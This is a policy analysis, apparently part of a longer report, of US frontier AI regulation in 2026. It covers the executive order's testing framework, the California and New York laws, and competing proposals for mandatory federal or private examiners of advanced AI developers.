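In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order created a voluntary testing framework and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. According to the technology company Enterprise DNA (2026), developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finalized the framework in August without publishing it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October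 which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description is fair if companies are afraid to refuse, and they have some reason to be, since the government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 ten days after the order.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the news site TensorFeed. These developers must publish a safety framework and, before each release, a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risk. The state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks, which makes their promises enforceable but also gives them a reason to promise little.

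New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that among state bills generally, the most demanding failed and those that became law resembled what companies already did. So it is unsurprising that OpenAI (2026) could publish a document matching its existing practices to California's law and the EU Code.

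Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a further step that US senators have discussed, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer that ignored a failed test would have trouble meeting this duty, even without a numerical standard. Lawmakers who wanted such a standard could borrow from FAR.AI's Minimal Standard or GovAI's proposed safeguard levels, but a fixed test would encourage developers to train their systems to pass it.

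### Should independent examiners be mandatory?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US legislative proposal from November, would put federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. Government agencies would first have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels with required safeguards for each, like the ones the government already uses for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models to test whether the safeguards matched the hazard. They would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or content moderation.

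Two other proposals would use private examiners. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would make very large developers retain a verifier that the government licenses and oversees (Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). An August blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would start with government examiners and add accredited private ones only when the private market could resist capture by the companies it examines. That order makes sense, because a verifier that depends on a few large customers has a strong reason to keep them happy.

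The main argument for mandatory examiners is that outsiders now see only what developers choose to show them. In September, ARI (2026), FAR.AI and other organizations told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. (FAR.AI tests models for developers, so it might gain work from such a law.) A legal right of entry would prevent examiners from losing access for 17 days because a government asked companies to withhold their models. Examiners present throughout development could also raise problems before the developer announced a launch date, and inspect the account monitoring and bans that outside testers rarely get to study.

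Opponents worry about cost and duplication. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that differing state rules are costly and confusing, and that a federal law should replace them. One national body of examiners could meet this objection to having many sets of rules. Unlike Londono, the organizations that wrote to the Senate want states to remain free to go beyond federal law.

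Oversight may also favor large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues this about the unpublished White House framework, which big developers had seen and most open-source developers had not. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage. Hosting a team of examiners would still be easier for a large company than for a small one, which is a good reason to limit the duty to the largest developers.

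Federal examiners would also work for an administration with its own interests, and the request to CAISSI's staff shows how easily a testing body can come under political pressure. Full access creates security risks because each additional person who can reach the parameters increases the chance of theft. American examiners would have no authority over Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models can be downloaded by attackers anywhere.

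The hardest part of the November proposal is probably the hazard scale. The agencies would have six months to decide how much resistance each level of danger requires, which developers and testers have failed to agree on in several years. Before the scale is set, examiners could still usefully check whether the system on sale is the one that testers examined, how long bans take in practice, and what share of simulated misuse the monitoring catches. Developers already rely on such facts when they argue that a system is safe, and checking them doesn't require agreement on how safe a system must be.
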